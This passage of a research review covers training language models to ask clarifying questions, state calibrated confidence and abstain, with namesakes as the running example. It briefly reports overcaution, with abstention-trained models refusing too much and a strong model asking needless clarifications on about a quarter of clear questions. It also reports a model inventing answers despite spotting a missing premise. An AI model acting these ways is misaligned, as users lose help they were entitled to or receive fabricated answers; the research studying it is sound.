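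The training did much less to improve decisions about when to ask. In the Llama 2 version, the model's choice to ask or answer matched the human labels for ambiguity 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random choices with the same number of questions. The model was somewhat better at answering directly when the question was clear and its answer was right (61.9 against 55.4 percent).

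Llama 2 had an F1 score of 28.3 with examples based on its own competing answers and 25.9 with examples based on human labels. The difference was smaller for the other two models, whose examples also came from Llama 2's answers. This suggests that clarification training should use cases that are ambiguous for the model being trained. However, sampling a model's answers would miss an ambiguous name if the model always answers about the same famous person.

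### Rewarding the question itself

Reinforcement learning has a model generate many responses, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, used it to reward clarifying questions directly. Their 25,000 training dialogues, written by Claude Sonnet 4, involved tasks such as booking a restaurant or a train, with ambiguities added along the way. The reward had two parts:

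- a format score, for putting the reasoning and the clarifying question between the right markers
- a quality score, from a language model that judged whether the question was relevant, clear and specific and would help complete the task

The reward did not depend on whether the booking succeeded. Even so, the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in simulated conversations rose from 25.6 to 46.2 percent, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 44.1 percent. The average conversation also shortened from 8.1 to 5.8 turns.

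Most of this gain doesn't seem to require reinforcement learning. A model trained on pairs of dialogues, one that succeeds with a clarifying question and one that fails without it, reached 45.7 percent, while a model trained only to imitate good dialogues reached 28.8 percent.

The reward included no penalty for needless questions, and the format score gave full marks only to responses that contained a question. The shorter conversations suggest that the model didn't ask too many questions here. But the researchers tested it on the same set of dialogues they had used to build the training data, and they warn that in other settings the reward could produce long or repetitive questions.

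### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can also teach a model to state how likely its answer is to be right. A model is calibrated if about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, then reward it with

a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p². The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer with an accurate confidence. For two equally likely namesakes, a stated confidence of 0.5 earns 0.25 on average, and full confidence earns nothing.

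A logarithmic penalty would make training favour obviously wrong answers to hard questions. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with confidence 0.5, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each require two passages of text, after removing one, both or neither of the passages. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, mathematics and science. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

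| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. Compared with no training, it also improved calibration on the other sets, though by less than half as much as on similar questions. Rewarding only right answers made calibration on those sets worse than with no training.

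A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62 percent of the time would have an error of zero if it stated 62 percent confidence in every answer. The trained model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, as it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 69 percent of the time.

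In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on calibrated examples made the model less overconfident but no better at recognising its mistakes. Its calibration error on unfamiliar tasks fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 61 percent of the time, down from 66 percent.

A single confidence figure still mixes doubt about which person is meant with doubt about the facts. But unlike measuring doubt from a model's outputs, the calibration reward compares answers with the truth, so a model loses points for confidently giving the wrong birthplace for lesser-known namesakes. The model can then learn to be less confident about shared names if its hidden states distinguish them from names that only one person has. If they don't, the best it can do is state its average accuracy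 across both kinds of name.

### Teaching a model to decline

Abstention training usually starts by finding out which questions the model can answer. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes the standard approach, which labels questions the original model answers correctly as known and those it gets wrong as unknown. Training then aims to preserve the correct answers and replace the wrong ones with refusals.

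This division can go wrong when two people share a name. If the expected answer to "Where was Marta Oldenkamp born?" is Utrecht, the glaciologist's birthplace, a model that has only ever produced facts about the glaciologist will answer correctly, and the question will count as known. Training then reinforces the habit of answering without asking which woman the user means.

The usual side effect of training models to abstain is that they refuse too much or too little, as *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier work. The test format can also cause refusals. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) finds that adding an "Unknown" option leads models to abstain on problems they can solve. A higher abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises its limits.

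Some models already detect that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) examines problems that can't be solved because a premise is missing, such as a calculation that needs an opening rate the problem doesn't give. Even when Qwen3-4B identified the missing premise in its written reasoning, it made up an answer more than 40 percent of the time. To correct this, the model was trained on a single unanswerable problem to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. Only the copy was given a two-sentence instruction about abstaining.

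Ten training steps reduced these overrides nearly tenfold and improved accuracy on seven benchmarks. Probes showed no change in the model's internal detection of missing premises, so the training must have worked by connecting an existing signal to the model's answers, much as fine-tuning seems to connect the familiarity of a name to refusals. Such training could help a model that separates two namesakes internally but never mentions that there are two, but not a model that has merged them, because there would be no signal to connect.

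### Asking which object the user means

Research on ambiguous reference is closer to the problem of shared names. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses dialogues between shoppers and an assistant. A shopper might ask "What size is that jacket?" when the shop has several jackets. The model receives the conversation and a list of candidate objects with details such as brand, price and position. It can name one object or ask about one detail. If it asks, a scripted shopper always answers truthfully.

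A model earns 1 point for naming the right object, loses 1 for naming the wrong one and loses 0.1 for each question it asks, up to a limit of three questions. This is the earlier scoring rule with λ = 1 and c = 0.1. If two jackets are equally likely, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking one question that identifies the right jacket and then naming it scores 0.9.

The researchers compared four ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

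- Imitation copies an ideal questioner who always asks about the detail that best divides the remaining candidates.
- GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, scores whole conversations against one another.
- ArCHer also trains a second component to estimate the value of each step.
- BACE, the researchers' own method, freezes the imitation model and trains only a small component that chooses between the question and the answer the model proposes. It also keeps track of which candidates remain.

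They tested each method on 2,483 dialogues, of which 1,701 needed no question:

| Method | Asked needlessly | Failed to ask when needed | Right object | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52% | 74% | 78% | 0.49 |
| Instructed to answer at once | 0% | 100% | 79% | 0.58 |
| Imitation | 0% | 0% | 99% | 0.94 |
| GRPO | 0% | 0% | 98% | 0.93 |
| ArCHer | 0% | 0% | 98% | 0.92 |
| BACE | 0% | 0.1% | 99% | 0.94 |

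The untrained model asked many questions, but very few of them helped. In a smaller set of dialogues, 234 of its 368 opening questions were offers or follow-ups, such as whether the shopper needed anything else, and only six asked which object the shopper meant. It therefore scored lower than it would have by always guessing. (Its prompt didn't mention that it had to identify an object, which makes the comparison with the trained versions somewhat unfair.)

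The near-perfect decisions about when to ask are less impressive than they look, because the list contains only one object in an unambiguous dialogue and a model can decide by checking the list's length. Models learned to make this decision almost perfectly from as few as 150 training examples. Khebour and Krishnaswamy acknowledge the problem and treat choosing the question and deciding when to stop as the real tests.

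Dialogues that needed two or more questions were harder. When two questions were necessary, imitation stopped after exactly two in 89 percent of dialogues, BACE in 85 percent, GRPO in 70 percent and ArCHer in 65 percent. GRPO and ArCHer typically stopped too early. In one dialogue with eight candidates, asking for the brand left five and asking for the side of the shop left two, and then both methods guessed wrong. In the 48 dialogues that needed three or more questions, BACE did best at 83 percent, against 67 percent for imitation, though the difference is somewhat uncertain with so few cases.

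BACE ended up following the rule "ask while more than one candidate remains" in more than 99 percent of its decisions. A search assistant could apply the same rule to people who share a name if it had a reliable list of them, for example from a database that gives each person a separate number. Without such a list, the model would have to produce the candidates itself, which fails if it has merged them into one person.

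### Questions that only look ambiguous

*A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) tests a harder version of the decision, in which the model has to find the candidates in a conversation or in retrieved documents. One user asks whether "the language" that descended from Common Brittonic is still spoken, but the documents describe Welsh, Breton and Cornish, which all descended from it. The model has to ask which one the user means, and preferably list the options.

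Their dataset of 3,892 examples contains 1,071 ambiguous questions, 2,000 plainly clear ones and 821 that look ambiguous but aren't. For instance, "When are the services of this division available?" is clear if the user has just mentioned working in the Northeast division. To get such examples, the researchers had a language model write questions meant to be ambiguous, then kept those that people could resolve from the conversation.

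They fine-tuned small models on 3,509 examples and tested them on the other 383. The table shows how often each model made the right decision:

| Model | Ambiguous | Plainly clear | Clear but looks ambiguous | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-3B, fine-tuned | 91% | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, instructions only | 27% | 88% | 56% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 48% | 91% | 92% | 79% |
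| GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions only | 93% | 73% | 48% | 73% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model than GPT-4o, caught nearly all the ambiguous questions but also asked for clarification on more than a quarter of the clear ones. GPT-4o missed about half of the ambiguous questions. A stronger model therefore doesn't necessarily balance these two errors better when given only instructions.

The column for lookalikes probably exaggerates how often GPT-5.6 Sol would ask needlessly in ordinary use, because those questions had already fooled one language model. People also find them difficult. When two of the researchers relabelled 80 examples, all four of their disagreements were among the 20 lookalikes.

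The lookalikes turned out to be essential for training. He and colleagues trained Granite-4.0-micro, another small model, with and without them:

| Training data | Ambiguous | Plainly clear | Clear but looks ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 84.6% | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Without lookalikes | 97.1% | 97.5% | 35.4% |

Without the lookalikes, the model detected more ambiguous questions, but mainly because it asked whenever a question seemed vague. This version would have scored slightly higher on a test with only ambiguous and plainly clear questions.

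Fine-tuning also improved the clarifying questions. When documents were available, the fine-tuned Granite-4.1-3B listed 91 percent of the expected options. GPT-5.6 Sol listed only 64 percent, although its lists were 96 percent correct. An incomplete list could harm users asking about namesakes, since someone who means a Michael Jordan left off the list may not realise that the assistant could have helped.

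The same fine-tuned model made no wrong decisions on the test questions that came with documents, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because that part of the test had no lookalikes. The people who wrote its ambiguous questions were also told to use general phrases such as "the park" without naming one. A model could learn to recognise those phrases without comparing the documents, but that would not help it when two things share a name.

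### Whether the skill transfers

He et al. also tested the fine-tuned Granite-4.0-micro on conversations about banking and telecommunications, which were absent from its training data. It made the right decision 92.6 percent of the time on banking and 90.2 percent on telecommunications, close to its 92.4 percent on familiar subjects. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.7 and 63.4 percent. This is good evidence that the skill carries over to new subjects. But the researchers built the new questions the same way as the old ones, so the test doesn't show whether the skill carries over to new kinds of ambiguity.

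None of these experiments reports separate results for people with the same name, or for names left out of the training data. A model trained on a mixture of ambiguities may also misidentify why a question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie compared the reasons that models and people gave for calling a question ambiguous, and found that models cited shared identities more often and unclear scope less often. A model might therefore ask which Marta Oldenkamp the user means when the user has only left out which period of her career the question concerns.

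Questions about category boundaries need a different response. A user who asks whether a sticking plaster is clothing can't settle the matter by explaining which plaster they mean. The model could ask what the answer is for, since the definition of clothing may differ between a customs form and a dress code, or it could reply that people disagree. Scoring that accepts only "yes" or "no" penalises both responses.

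In principle, the calibration reward could handle such cases. Suppose 60 percent of people say that an item belongs to a category, and each training example uses the judgment of one randomly chosen person. The best response is "yes" with a confidence of 0.6, which receives an average reward of 0.36, compared with 0.2 for "yes" with full confidence. The reward would therefore train the model to match its confidence to the share of people who agree with its answer. No one seems to have tested this, or tested whether training a model to ask about ambiguous references also makes it better at recognising borderline cases.

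### Detecting wording or detecting confusion

A model could pass most of these tests by learning what ambiguous questions look like, without detecting any confusion in what it has learned. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) provides good evidence that wording can account for much of a high score. On SelfAware, a popular set of answerable and unanswerable questions, a simple program that only counts the words in each question separated the two kinds with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes on hidden states scored 0.97 to 0.99, so most of what they detected was available from the words alone.

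The probes did pick up something beyond wording. A probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76 on questions built in a different way, and a probe trained on those scored 0.64 on SelfAware. But this test used one small model, and answerable questions differ from unanswerable ones in many ways that have nothing to do with the model's own knowledge. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that SelfAware labels a question such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable no matter which model receives it. They propose to estimate a model's awareness of its own knowledge by subtraction:

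awareness ≈ score from hidden states − score from the question alone

This would be a useful correction for clarification training too, although it assumes that the two sources of information simply add up.

A fairer test keeps the question the same and changes the evidence that determines the right response. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) does this with models that answer questions about their surroundings, where the same question may be answerable in one scene and unanswerable in another. Models fine-tuned to abstain gave identical answers across scenes. Whether they abstained depended largely on particular words in the question, such as "who" and "design", because they had learned to use the text rather than the visual evidence to decide when to abstain.

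Other results suggest that asking can depend partly on a model's own uncertainty. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models follow instructions to place pieces, some of which are easy to confuse. All three models in one test asked more often when their estimates of which piece the user meant were more spread out, and almost all their questions named the confusable piece. But this uncertainty poorly predicted when a model would place the wrong piece. The task also gives the model the pieces, so it doesn't have to recall from training that there are several.

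For namesakes, the equivalent test would change what the model has learned and keep the question the same. Researchers could train three copies of a model on invented biographies in which the name Marta Oldenkamp appears equally often:

1. The first copy learns about one woman with that name.
2. The second learns about a glaciologist and a cellist, with enough context to keep them apart.
3. The third learns about the same two women from texts with so little context that it merges them, which a probe can confirm.

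All three would then get the same clarification training, using other names, before answering the question "Where was Marta Oldenkamp born?" The three possible explanations for asking make different predictions:

| Copy | Asks because of the wording | Asks because it has learned about two people | Asks because it detects its own confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One woman | Same rate as the others | Rarely | Rarely |
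| Two women, kept apart | Same rate as the others | Often | Rarely |
| Two women, merged | Same rate as the others | Rarely | Often |

The middle column is the most that anyone could reasonably expect from training. If the third copy has merged the women completely, its hidden states contain no difference for it to detect. A partial merger is more interesting, because a probe can still separate the women even though the model gives both the same birthplace. If clarification training led that copy to ask, it would show that training can teach a model to use a remaining distinction before its answers reflect it.

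No published study seems to have run this test with shared names. It would take fairly little compute and data collection, since the models in the clarification experiments have only a few billion parameters and the biographies can be synthetic. The name would have to be equally familiar to all three copies, because an unfamiliar name alone can trigger a refusal. Researchers would also have to count requests for clarification separately from refusals, since only a request for clarification indicates that the model has information about more than one person.
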